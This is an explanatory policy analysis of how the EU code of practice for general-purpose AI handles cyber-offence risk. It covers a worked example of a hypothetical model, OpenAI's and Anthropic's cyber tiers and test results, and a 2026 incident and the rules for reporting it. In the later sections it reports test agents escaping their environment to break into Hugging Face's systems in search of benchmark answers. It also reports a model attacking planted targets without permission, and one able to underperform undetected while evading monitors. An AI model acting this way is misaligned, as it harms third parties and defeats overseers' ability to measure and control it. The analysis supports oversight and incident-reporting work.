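Six months later, the company wants to release Heron 2 Mini, a smaller and cheaper model that also falls under the systemic-risk rules. The company may be able to avoid some of the work by showing that Mini is "similarly safe or safer" than a safe reference model.

Heron 2 can be the reference model because it has completed the full process, the company found its risks acceptable and the AI Office has its Model Report. A model that was on the market before the code was published on 10 July 2025 can also be a reference model, even without a full assessment. In either case, the signatory must know enough about the model and have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. A company can normally use its own models, but it would rarely know enough about a rival's to use one.

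Mini then has to meet three conditions for cyber offence:

1. The company does not reasonably foresee any materially different risk scenario.
2. Mini scores no higher than Heron 2, within a negligible margin of error, on light benchmarks of both general and cyber capabilities. The company may disregard a minor improvement that does not materially increase the risk.
3. No known difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and the company has no other reason to expect one.

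If Mini were weaker than Heron 2 but available for download, it could still fail the third condition because it lacked the safeguards that made Heron 2 acceptable. Low cost could matter too, since an attacker might run thousands of copies at once.

If Mini passes, the company does not have to use outside evaluators for cyber offence or give independent evaluators free access to study that risk after release. It still has to identify the risks, run the benchmarks and explain in the Model Report why Mini qualifies. The exemption applies to one risk at a time, so Mini could qualify for cyber offence and still need full testing for harmful manipulation.

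The company could not have used this route for Heron 2 itself, with Heron 1 as the reference. Heron 2 completed three intrusions and Heron 1 completed none, which is more than a minor improvement and led the company to consider new scenarios.

Heron 2 could later lose its status as a safe reference model, perhaps because of a serious flaw in its safeguards. The company would then have six months to find another reference or complete the work it had skipped for Mini, which is a long time when people are already using Mini.

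### What goes into the Model Report

Commitment 7 requires a Model Report, which the company gives to the AI Office. It covers the whole model and all its systemic risks. For cyber offence, Heron 2's report has to include:

- a detailed justification of why the risk is acceptable, including the safety margin, and the foreseeable conditions under which that would change;
- how the company made the decision to release the model, and whether outsiders influenced it;
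- the results of the risk modelling and the estimates of harm, with the main assumptions and uncertainties;
- a comparison of the risk with safeguards in place and with the model's capabilities fully drawn out;
- all evaluation results relevant to the risk, with an explanation of the tasks, scoring and elicitation, and comparisons across model versions and with human baselines where applicable;
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation;
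- the access, time and other resources that internal and outside testers had;
- the safeguards, why they are appropriate and robust enough, and their limits;
- any available reports from outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows, and the reasons for choosing those evaluators.

If no outsider had tested Heron 2, the company would have to explain which exception applied. The evaluators keep control over publishing their findings, and including a report does not mean the company agrees with it.

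A human baseline makes Heron 2's score of three out of ten easier to interpret. If professional security testers completed eight of the same exercises and IT staff with no security training completed none, Heron 2 would be well below the professionals but already useful to people with little skill. If the professionals completed only two, the same score would be much more alarming.

In its justification, the company might state that the risk is acceptable as long as the safeguards remove at least 64% of the increase, no more than 200 groups attempt these attacks each year and Heron 2 gets no new tools. The AI Office would know from these specific conditions when to ask for a new assessment, whereas a promise to reconsider "if circumstances change" would be of little use.

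Five samples may not be very informative. If the company picks five of the ten intrusion attempts at random, the chance that it misses all three successes is 21/252, or about 8%. The code partly deals with this by also requiring any records that materially help in understanding the risk, which would surely include the successful intrusions. The AI Office can also ask for more samples, and would probably need to for an evaluation with thousands of short questions.

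In the report, the company must also describe how it plans to develop the model over the next six months and how future versions may differ. It must include information that helps the AI Office understand any material change Heron 2 makes to the wider risk landscape, such as a training method that makes capable models much cheaper to build.

A complete report may still be hard to compare with another company's. GovAI found that providers use different methods, baselines and report formats for biological risk, and the code gives them similar freedom for cyber offence. Small and medium-sized companies may also give less detail where their size and capacity make this necessary.

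### Deadlines and updates

Suppose the company releases Heron 2 on Monday 1 March 2027. The table shows how the code's time limits would apply.

| Invented date | What happens | Rule in the code |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January to 5 February 2027 | Main evaluations | At least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods |
| 15 February | Last day to confirm the Framework | Two weeks before release, or four weeks after notifying the Commission about the model if that is earlier |
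| 22 February | AI Office has the Framework | Five business days after the company confirms it |
| 1 March | Release; AI Office has the Model Report | By the time the model goes on the market |
| 22 March | Last day for a delayed Model Report | Up to 15 business days late, under certain conditions |
| 1 September | Updated Model Report | At least every six months for a signatory's most capable models |

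The code does not require the company to wait for the AI Office's approval. If the full report arrives on the morning of 1 March, customers can start using Heron 2 the same day.

The company may delay the report by up to 15 business days if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. It must still provide an interim report without delay that gives the reasons for release and any information about changes to the wider risk landscape. The interim report does not have to include the full evaluation results, samples or outside reports. The AI Office could therefore have the company's conclusion but only part of the evidence for it during the first three weeks after release. This matters for cyber offence because attackers can start using a new model as soon as it is released.

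After release, the company has to keep monitoring how people use Heron 2 and what it can do. It must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. It can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for instance because publication would materially increase the risk. CADE reports that the AI Office discussed at the July Taskforce meeting how information on real-world use could complement pre-release tests. For Heron 2, abuse records might show that far more than 200 groups were attempting attacks.

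The company must update the report within a reasonable time if something materially undermines the report's justification, such as a new jailbreak, a better testing method or a serious incident. Serious incidents also have separate reporting rules. If the company decides to change Heron 2, for example by connecting it to a new hacking tool, and the change materially affects the model's capabilities, the company must finish the new assessment and report before releasing the change. In both cases, the AI Office must have the updated report within five business days of its approval.

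The six-monthly update applies even if nothing has gone wrong. The company can skip it only if Heron 2's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed since the last report, if another model will replace Heron 2 as the company's most capable model within a month, or if Heron 2 counts as similarly safe or safer for every identified risk.

### What the public gets to see

The company sends the Model Report to the AI Office, not to the public. Under Measure 10.2, it must publish a high-level summary of the assessment results and safeguards only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. It can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would make the safeguards less effective. It does not have to publish a summary for a similarly safe or safer model.

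A detailed account of how Heron 2 completed its three intrusions or a list of requests that the filters fail to catch could help an attacker, so there are good reasons to leave such details out of a cyber report. But hospitals and software companies have to prepare for what the model can do, so there is a strong argument that publishing some information is necessary to mitigate the risk.

CSET criticises these limits because they greatly reduce outside scrutiny. Heron 2's public summary might say that the model reached Tier 2, that outside experts tested it and that only vetted users have access to its full cyber capabilities. It could leave out the score of 3 out of 10, the EUR 10 million limit and the finding that the release depends on safeguards removing at least 64% of the added risk.

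## How signatories define and measure cyber risk

Every signatory must write its own cyber tiers, as the company behind Heron 2 did. OpenAI has published the wording of its three tiers and detailed test results for GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026. Astra appears to have reached the highest tier. The code requires at least one tier that a company's models have not reached, so OpenAI needs a fourth tier.

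### What the companies have published

OpenAI (2026) announced its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026. The document serves as both the company's public summary of the Framework that the code requires and the equivalent document under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. OpenAI also keeps its older Preparedness Framework, which sets its internal rules and sometimes goes beyond what the law requires.

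Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the Californian requirement. It has capability tiers and covers cyber offence, sabotage, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The framework does not cover harmful manipulation, so Anthropic would have to cover this risk elsewhere to satisfy the code.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) compares the code with several companies' policies, including version 3.0 of Google's Frontier Safety Framework and xAI's Risk Management Framework. Google's version dates from 22 September 2025, about ten weeks after the code, and xAI's from 20 August.

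xAI's thresholds fit the code poorly. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), xAI treats offensive cyber skill as one of several dual-use capabilities and defines catastrophic misuse by expected deaths and economic damage. Under the code, such figures can only supplement capability tiers. They are also hard to test, because getting from a count of break-ins to a number of deaths takes a chain of assumptions like the one for Heron 2.

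### OpenAI's three tiers

OpenAI defines cyber offence in almost the same words as the code, but leaves out critical infrastructure as an example of a critical system. Its tiers describe what a model can do. In the table, a zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about, and a hardened target is a system that its owner has set up to resist attack.

| Tier | What the model can do | Some of OpenAI's examples |
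|---|---|---|
| 1 | Give help equivalent to public resources, or material technical help with live operations that use known methods | Explaining published exploits; campaigns affecting several organisations; advice that keeps a campaign going for longer |
| 2 | Give small organisations substantial uplift by removing bottlenecks to scaling, for instance by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, or the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant" flaws | Increasing the volume of existing attacks; finding and exploiting flaws in novel ways; long stealthy campaigns or short aggressive ones |
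| 3 | With tools but no human help, develop working zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems; or devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone | Running its own campaigns; adapting to hardened defences; sustaining an operation from start to finish |

All three tiers describe capabilities, as the code requires, but it is less clear that they are measurable. Testers could interpret "many", "reasonably hardened" and "operationally relevant" differently. OpenAI sets performance levels for its tests in advance, but the framework does not include them. A model that scores below the level has probably not reached the tier. If a model scores above it, OpenAI decides whether it has reached the tier by making a "holistic judgment" that draws on other evidence, such as red-teaming by experts.

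OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical report that accompanied the model, gives an indicative threshold of 31% for a virology test, based on what the top fifth of experts score, but gives no threshold for any cyber test. METR's sample framework sets a cyber tier at a 50% success rate on eight-hour challenges, which shows that a company can define such a tier numerically, even if the number is open to dispute.

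Tier 2 is the closest match for the code's definition of cyber offence. It covers uplift to small organisations, which lowers the barriers to entry, and the removal of bottlenecks to scaling, which increases the potential impact. Tier 3 is far beyond what the definition requires, since a model could enable large-scale, sophisticated attacks while still relying on people to guide it. Even Tier 1 includes campaigns affecting several organisations, some of which could be large, although attacks using known methods would often not be "sophisticated".

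The framework also gives a scale of damage, which the code does not. OpenAI's definition of systemic risk includes contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, figures that probably come from the Californian law. If these figures were a minimum, they would set a higher bar than anything in the code. They would exclude a thousand separate ransomware attacks costing EUR 2 million each, even though the total damage would be EUR 2 billion. But OpenAI says only that its definition includes harm on this scale, so it could still count such attacks.

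The public summary omits two things that the code requires in a Framework. The first is a list of safeguards for each cyber tier. The summary contains only a general promise to match safeguards to a model's capabilities and not to release a model whose remaining risk is too high. The second is an estimate of when a model will exceed the highest tier reached so far. The full version that goes to the AI Office may contain both.

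OpenAI's rule on updating Model Reports looks slightly looser than the code's. OpenAI does not consider a six-monthly update necessary unless a model's capabilities have "materially" changed. The code's exception also requires that the model's tendencies and access to tools be unchanged.

### From High to Critical in seven months

The Preparedness Framework has two thresholds for cyber capability, High and Critical. In a post on cyber resilience, OpenAI described a High model as one that can develop working zero-day remote exploits against well-defended systems, or meaningfully assist complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites. The definition of Critical matches that of Tier 3 almost word for word.

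Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a model rated High until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A model rated Critical also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. This matters for cyber offence because a model under development can attack other people's systems if it gets out of its test environment.

OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in February 2026. On 31 July, two days before the Commission's enforcement powers began, it published a statement on the EU's rules, *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026). OpenAI used cybersecurity as its example of a field that needs "dynamic and practical governance", because the same capabilities help defenders and attackers. It pointed to its trusted access programme for defenders and its work since May with European cyber agencies and operators of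 critical infrastructure. It asked for pragmatic, proportionate and flexible rules. The statement did not mention tiers or test results.

A week later, OpenAI had to apply its own rules because it could not rule out that Astra, then still in development, had reached Critical. It announced this in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, having reached the conclusion the night before from tests run over the previous few days. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI acted before it had confirmed the result, which is the kind of safety margin the code asks for.

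By 1 September the company had decided that Astra did meet the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the safeguards that followed:

- Only a small group of testers would get Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities at first. Other defenders would follow through an access programme called Daybreak Blue.
- OpenAI trained the model to refuse more reliably. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.
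- Accounts that looked risky got a more cautious version of the model's behaviour.
- Automated monitors would read the model's reasoning and actions and stop activity that might be unauthorised.

At this refusal rate, the other safeguards must catch about one jailbreak attempt in twelve, and a determined attacker can make many attempts. The monitoring adds substantial computing overhead, which Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put at about 20%.

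OpenAI made its judgement about Astra under the Preparedness Framework. Tier 3 of its Frontier Governance Framework is worded so similarly that Astra must belong there too, unless the company interprets the same words differently in the two documents. Tier 3 is the highest tier in the Frontier Governance Framework as published in May.

Constantin reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published that day, justifies stronger safeguards by citing early evidence about Astra and an incident in which agents taking a cyber test broke into systems at Hugging Face. The code obliges a company to add a tier when a model reaches the limit of its existing framework, though rewriting the rules just after that happens could look self-serving. The main question is whether the new version keeps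 the old threshold and its safeguards in place below the added tier.

### How OpenAI tested Astra

OpenAI used public benchmarks, private tests and long trials supervised by experts. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser, and the fix for each. The model has to turn each flaw into an exploit and earns partial credit for intermediate steps. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort tested.

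OpenAI thought this result might be inflated. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different one from 2024 and used that to take control. The company therefore built a second version with 20 serious flaws that became public only after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better than Sol on these too. It also found two flaws that nobody had reported and used them in its attacks.

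ExploitGym is larger, with 869 flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system). An attempt counts as a success only if the model runs its own code on the target and a second AI agent confirms that the model used the intended flaw. Astra again beat Sol. The table shows some other results, including three from Irregular, a security company that tested Astra independently.

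| Test | Who ran it | Task | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench | OpenAI | Work out how 262 programs function without their source code (four attempts each) | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| Sandbox Bench | OpenAI | Break software like that used to contain AI models | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber | Irregular | Attack real software and hardware with no planted flaws | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
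| CyScenarioBench | Irregular | Carry out attacks with many stages | 59% | 27% |
| Atomic Challenges, evasion | Irregular | Short tasks in avoiding defences | 52% | 51% |

The gap on Sandbox Bench is large even for a test with only 22 tasks. If the two models were equally good, a split that favourable to Astra would occur only about one time in 500. The gap on evasion is negligible.

The expert-supervised trials come closest to the wording of the Critical threshold. OpenAI gave Astra a goal, the source code of a widely used browser and standard research tools, and let it run up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. The experts could step in for safety and check the results, but could not suggest ideas. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack, but the experts found this build of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public release. Astra adapted the attack to the public release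 in another 12 hours. In a similar trial on a hardened operating system, it went from an ordinary user account to full control within 12 hours.

OpenAI also tested whether its models would attack systems without permission, by placing tempting targets in the infrastructure surrounding the hardest ExploitGym tasks. Without its usual safeguards, Sol went after those targets in 56% of runs, while OpenAI recorded no attempts by Astra. Astra's result is encouraging for scenarios where an agent attacks on its own initiative. But OpenAI later added a caution to the system card that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

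### Did Astra really meet the threshold?

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* makes OpenAI's conclusion less clear-cut. It reports that the model found and exploited zero-days in widely used software and mobile devices. In one case, Astra took over a popular open-source database, including the latest release at the time. Irregular concluded that offensive use of Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems. But it saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges in FrontierCyber.

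The Critical threshold requires success against "many hardened real-world critical systems", or novel attacks on hardened targets. OpenAI's system card describes only two successful trials of this kind in detail, on the browser and the operating system. Two trials do not amount to "many" systems, although the zero-days that Irregular found add to the evidence.

Some of the disagreement may come from the word "hardened", since Irregular writes of "fully hardened" targets without defining the term. Irregular's testers may also have given Astra less time and fewer assistants than OpenAI did. Some of Astra's successes came with important defences switched off. One browser attack ran without the content sandbox, which limits the damage a hijacked web page can do. A real attacker would have needed another flaw to escape the sandbox.

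OpenAI could have argued from this evidence that Astra had reached only the High threshold. Classifying it as Critical delayed parts of the model's development and release and committed the company to expensive safeguards. This counts against the idea that companies always interpret their own thresholds in the most convenient way, though it is only one case.

### Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview

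Anthropic's published results for Claude Mythos Preview rely more on simulated networks. According to *Section 3*, an online summary of the model's system card, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete one of the private practice networks from start to finish. These networks contained realistic weaknesses such as outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. The model also completed a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert more than ten hours, which no other frontier model had done.

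The conclusion was that the model could attack small company networks on its own if their security was weak, meaning no active defences, little monitoring and slow responses. It failed on a practice network of the kind that controls industrial equipment, and found no new exploits in a properly configured test environment with up-to-date software. Its performance kept improving as testers let it produce more text, so the results are a minimum estimate of its ability.

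Under OpenAI's tiers, these results look more like Tier 2 than Tier 3, because the successes were against weak targets. Even Tier 2 is uncertain, since OpenAI's description of it mentions "reasonably hardened" targets. The ten-hour attack suggests that the model may have been near or above METR's sample tier, but a single success does not establish a 50% success rate. The same results can therefore lead to different answers under different companies' tiers.

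In April 2026, *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says* (Landauro, 2026) reported that the Commission and Anthropic were discussing the company's models, including cyber security models not yet available in the EU. A Commission spokesman said Anthropic's commitment to the code obliged it to assess and mitigate risks from a service that "may or may not be offered in Europe".

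### From one break-in to a large-scale attack

The definition of cyber offence gives four examples of how a model might help attackers, and the published tests cover them unevenly. They cover vulnerability discovery and exploit generation well. Most of OpenAI's benchmarks measure one or the other, and the results are hard to dispute because running an exploit shows whether it works.

Operational use is harder to test. CyScenarioBench and Anthropic's practice networks test whether a model can get through many stages of an attack and recover from mistakes. Astra was far better than Sol at finding flaws, but Irregular found it hardly better at avoiding defences, which suggests that results may depend on whether a practice network has defenders. Large campaigns give defenders many chances to detect them, so weak evasion could limit the damage more than the headline scores suggest.

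None of the tests that OpenAI and Irregular describe measure attack scaling directly, because nobody can ethically release a model against a thousand real companies to see how many it breaks into. The nearest substitute is the cost of each successful solution, which Irregular estimated was about a third as high with Astra as with Sol, assuming the same price per unit of text. If an attacker's budget is the main limit, that could mean three times as many attacks.

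A single success can also be evidence of large-scale risk if it exploits a flaw in widely used software, such as the database that Astra took over in Irregular's tests. But OpenAI and Irregular report the flaws they find to the software's maintainers, so testing also removes some of the opportunities for attack.

High scores are also more informative than low ones, because a model cannot write a working browser exploit by accident, but it can score low because of poor elicitation or sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). In adversarial trials in which OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform on tests without being detected. There is no evidence that it did so in the cyber tests. Still, a company that wants to show that a future model is below a tier will need more evidence than a low score.

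### When models outgrow the tests

A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them. OpenAI had used CVE-Bench and its internal capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model breaks into a system to find hidden text, to decide whether a model was High. It retired both because they were saturated. METR had listed CVE-Bench as a suitable benchmark a year earlier.

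The replacements may not last long. SRE-Bench was new in Astra's system card, and the model solved 99.2% of it. ExploitBench is already at 100%. FrontierCyber has more room, because Astra solved 63% of its easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. (The hard challenges were apparently not much harder than the medium ones for Astra, although Irregular had grouped them by predicted difficulty.)

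A model that gets full marks on the tests for High has still reached High, but those tests cannot show how far it is from the next tier. Tiers tied to a particular score also become less reliable over time. If a company had set its top cyber tier at 90% on ExploitBench, Astra would have passed it, but so might a later, cheaper model whose training data included the answers.

Describing tiers in words, as OpenAI does, avoids this problem because the company can change the tests and keep the tier, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether the new tests are as demanding as the old ones. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the description fixed, publish the current tests and passing scores beside it, and run the previous model on every new test. OpenAI already does the last of these with Sol for most of its benchmarks.

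### Pooling forecasts across companies

On 27 March 2026 the Signatory Taskforce discussed how companies should forecast when their models will reach higher tiers. According to Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks*, each provider would use structured methods to estimate when a future model might exceed the highest tier any of its models had reached. The code already requires such an estimate, so the structured methods were the main new element.

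The Commission was also considering industry-wide forecasts covering trends in computing capacity, algorithmic efficiency and data availability. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* describes one option, which was to combine different companies' estimates into an overall view, with regular updates. Research organisations presented possible approaches, but how companies would use them still had to be worked out.

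Each company knows only its own plans. By pooling their forecasts, companies could warn the AI Office of a jump in capability without any of them revealing its release schedule. Smaller signatories that cannot afford forecasting teams could use the combined figure as a starting point.

Companies' forecasts are hard to combine because their tiers differ. Suppose OpenAI expects to pass its Tier 3 in 2026 and another company expects to pass its own third tier in 2028. Averaging the dates to get 2027 would be meaningless if one tier requires zero-days in hardened systems and the other requires only automated phishing. Companies could instead forecast a shared milestone, such as solving half of FrontierCyber, and each could then work out what that would mean for its own tiers. Forecasts of computing capacity also avoid the problem, but they provide little information about hacking in particular.

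Forecasts also have to be frequent. OpenAI went from its first High model to its first Critical one in about seven months, but it promises to reassess its Frontier Governance Framework only every 12 months, or sooner if circumstances change. In its post on cyber resilience, it had written that it was planning as though each new model could reach High. That is a sensible precaution rather than a forecast, so hospitals and software companies can't tell from it how long they have to prepare for the next level.

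### Who checks the thresholds?

The Michael Dukakis Institute, a think tank, credits OpenAI with disclosing unusually well, even when the facts were against the company's interests. But it objects that Critical is "OpenAI's threshold, on OpenAI's scale, assessed by OpenAI", and that nobody outside the company can tell whether it corresponds to any other developer's threshold. The institute proposes a registry of systems that have crossed significant thresholds, listing the evidence for each classification, the tools the system can use and the safeguards it needs.

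The code partly addresses this for signatories by requiring them to justify their tiers and release decisions to the AI Office. The office receives Frameworks and Model Reports from every signatory with a systemic-risk model, so it can make comparisons that the public cannot. It should already have most of the information that the institute wants in its registry.

This reply is stronger against the objection that nobody checks companies' risk tiers than against the objection that nobody can compare them. The AI Office can reject a weak justification, but the code gives it no standard cyber tier to compare the justification with. If one company requires safeguards from Tier 2 and another waits until something like Tier 3, both may have explained their choices well, but attackers will use the second company's model.

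Common tests would help more than common risk tiers, and companies would probably resist sharing tiers. Irregular ran Astra and Sol on the same version of FrontierCyber, so its comparison does not depend on how OpenAI defines its Critical tier. If an outside tester did the same for the strongest models from Anthropic, Google and xAI, the AI Office could see whether companies apply similar safeguards to models with similar scores.

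## The incidents of 2026 and the duty to report

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their test environment during a hacking test and broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had told them to attack it. Providers of models with systemic risk must report "serious incidents" to the AI Office, and whether that duty covers a case like this depends largely on how it is worded.

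### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Hugging Face published the first public account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on 16 July. An AI agent had carried out the whole attack and reached a limited set of internal datasets and several of the company's credentials. Hugging Face had found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets that users download, but it was still checking whether the agent had reached customers' or partners' data. The company had reported the attack to law enforcement but did not yet know whose model the agent ran on.

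On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. The models were being tested on ExploitGym, one of the benchmarks OpenAI later used for Astra, with some of their usual refusals removed. They broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers. OpenAI called this an "unprecedented cyber incident". A week later it added that the models had also got into four accounts on other online services.

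OpenAI published a fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 26 August. It traced most of the attack to an internal research model. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part, repeating one step of the attack and copying some private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that the attack affected 41 production servers and four private code repositories, and that much of the activity took place within 13 hours.

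OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw agents reaching the internet without permission. After another alert on 27 June, on-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue, according to The Next Web. A third alert, on 19 July, led to the investigation that connected OpenAI's agents to Hugging Face a day later.

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* confirms that OpenAI notified EU authorities of the incident. The only evidence on timing is an article, *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, which quotes a Commission official speaking to reporters on 31 July. The official said that both companies had told the Commission about their incidents before the public heard about them, and did not rule out a more formal follow-up.

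### Four harms in the Act and one more in the code

Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined. Another law firm, Freshfields, points out that the Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents covers only high-risk AI systems, so it does not directly help with general-purpose models.

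Cyber-attacks are not on the Act's list. They appear in Measure 9.3 of the code, which sets deadlines for a signatory's initial report:

| What the model's involvement led to | In Article 3(49)? | Deadline for the initial report |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Yes | 2 days |
| A "serious cybersecurity breach, including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights and cyberattacks" | No | 5 days |
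| A death | Yes | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights | Yes | 15 days |

Companies must report a breach sooner than a death, probably because an attack can spread while they write the report. Breaches include the exfiltration of weights, in which a model's parameters leave their secure storage because a thief takes them or the model copies itself out. The category therefore covers attacks on the provider as well as on other organisations.

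It is less clear whether a breach must be reported if it causes none of the harms in the Act. Under the code's glossary, in the copy hosted by the Future of Life Institute, the Act's definition takes priority for any term defined in Article 3, including "serious incident". On a strict reading, a breach that caused none of those harms would not have to be reported, and the breach row would only shorten the deadline for breaches that did. For example, the report on a hack that wrecked a factory would be due in five days instead of 15.

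On the broader reading, signatories have promised to report every serious breach. Measure 9.3 supports this because it lists breaches as outcomes in their own right, alongside deaths and physical harm. So does the recital that directs signatories to interpret the code in light of its purpose. This reading is more natural, and a signatory would be taking a foolish risk if it failed to report a major hack because nobody could prove property damage. But a voluntary code cannot expand the duty in Article 55. If a breach led to none of the Act's four harms, the Commission would struggle to fine a company for not reporting it.

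### What a report must contain

Under Measure 9.2, a signatory must give the AI Office, and national authorities where applicable, at least the following information, to the best of its knowledge:

1. when the incident started and ended;
2. the harm, and who suffered it;
3. the chain of events that led to it;
4. the model involved;
5. a description of the available material on the model's involvement;
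6. what the company has done or intends to do in response;
7. what it recommends that the authorities do;
8. a root cause analysis, covering the model's outputs, the inputs behind them and any safeguards that failed;
9. any patterns from monitoring after release that may be connected to the incident, such as data on near misses.

The initial report needs only the first seven items. The company then updates the report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final report with all nine items within 60 days after that. It must keep its records for at least five years. The Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that, according to the Commission, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

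OpenAI's public statements show why the code allows companies to report in stages. On 21 July the company could name the main victim and two of the models. It disclosed the four accounts on other services on 28 July and published its analysis of the causes almost a month after that. If companies had to wait for all the facts before reporting, the AI Office would hear nothing during the weeks when a warning is most useful.

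### Which harm, and which deadline?

The Hugging Face intrusion does not fit the Act's list well. Nobody died, and neither company reported any harm to health. Even if a regulator counted a large software platform as critical infrastructure, the disruption was not irreversible, because Hugging Face rebuilt the affected servers. The stolen data and the repairs might amount to harm to property, but it is doubtful whether that harm was "serious". If the agents took personal data, that could infringe data protection law, which protects a fundamental right. Hugging Face had not established whether they did when it disclosed the intrusion.

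The intrusion easily fits the code's breach category. The agents gained full control of at least one production server and took credentials and private data. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters, which would arguably have been reportable even if they had never attacked Hugging Face. The duty to report depends on the outcome, not on which systemic risk the incident belongs to, so it does not matter here whether an unprompted attack counts as cyber offence.

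As a signatory, OpenAI therefore had five days to report. If the data protection point also applied, its 15-day limit would not have changed that deadline.

### When the clock starts

The five days run from when a signatory becomes "aware of the involvement of their model in the incident". A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the breach is enough to trigger the duty. OpenAI's timeline offers four possible starting points:

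| Possible start | What happened | Five-day deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert pointed to agents moving around OpenAI's own network | 2 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed an attack by an unknown agent | 21 July |
| 19 July | An alert led OpenAI to investigate | 24 July |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents to Hugging Face | 25 July |

For the attack on Hugging Face, the reporting period most plausibly began on 20 July. The disclosure of 16 July did not identify a model, and the alert of 19 July concerned OpenAI's own systems. The period probably ended on 25 July, although that was a Saturday, because the code uses "days" here and "business days" elsewhere.

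The June date is a problem for OpenAI only if the agents' activity inside its network was already a serious breach. By then agents had obtained administrator access to an internal service, but the staff on call did not think the evaluation had to stop. OpenAI has since acknowledged that the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not recognise the significance of the agents' activity. The code does not specify who in a company must be aware. If an engineer's knowledge counts, the reporting period can start before anyone senior understands what has happened, but if only senior managers' knowledge counts, a company with poor internal communication gets more time.

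If the official's account is right, the AI Office heard about the incident by 21 July, well within the deadline. But the informal warning may not have been an initial report with all seven items. If OpenAI sent a full initial report on 21 July, updates would have been due by 18 August and 15 September.

The deadline for the final report depends on when OpenAI resolved the incident. Under the glossary, resolving an incident requires measures to rectify the harm, where possible, and to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks. On 26 August, some of OpenAI's research was still waiting for security upgrades and its largest planned training run was on hold, so the incident was probably still unresolved. If OpenAI had resolved it on 30 September, the final report would have been due by 29 November.

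### Is an unreleased model covered?

The Next Web argues that Article 55 may not apply to the model that did most of the work, because a provider's duties begin when it places a model on the market. OpenAI described this model as an "internal-only research prototype" that it had never intended to release. That description closely matches Article 3's exclusion for research and prototyping.

Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, disagrees and argues that models a company never releases may still fall under the Act, so companies cannot assume that in-house work is out of scope. The code offers some support for this view, since signatories promise to track and report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", and a recital includes development before release in that lifecycle.

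This argument is strongest for a model that eventually goes on sale. If a company tests a model in March and releases it in June, it is reasonable to treat the March tests as part of the model's life under the Act. It is harder to make the same case for tests of a prototype that never reached the market.

The duty to report could also apply through the code's definition of a model, which covers different versions. If the prototype was an experimental version of a model that OpenAI sells, the company could not avoid the duty by giving it a separate name. OpenAI has described the prototype only as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which does not establish whether it was such a version.

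GPT-5.6 Sol itself is a much simpler case. Assuming it was on the EU market by July, OpenAI had to report serious incidents involving it. The agents in the test ran with reduced safeguards, unlike the product customers use, but the code's definition covers such versions. The agents also contributed directly to the breach by moving private data into a public dataset.

### Would the next incident be reportable?

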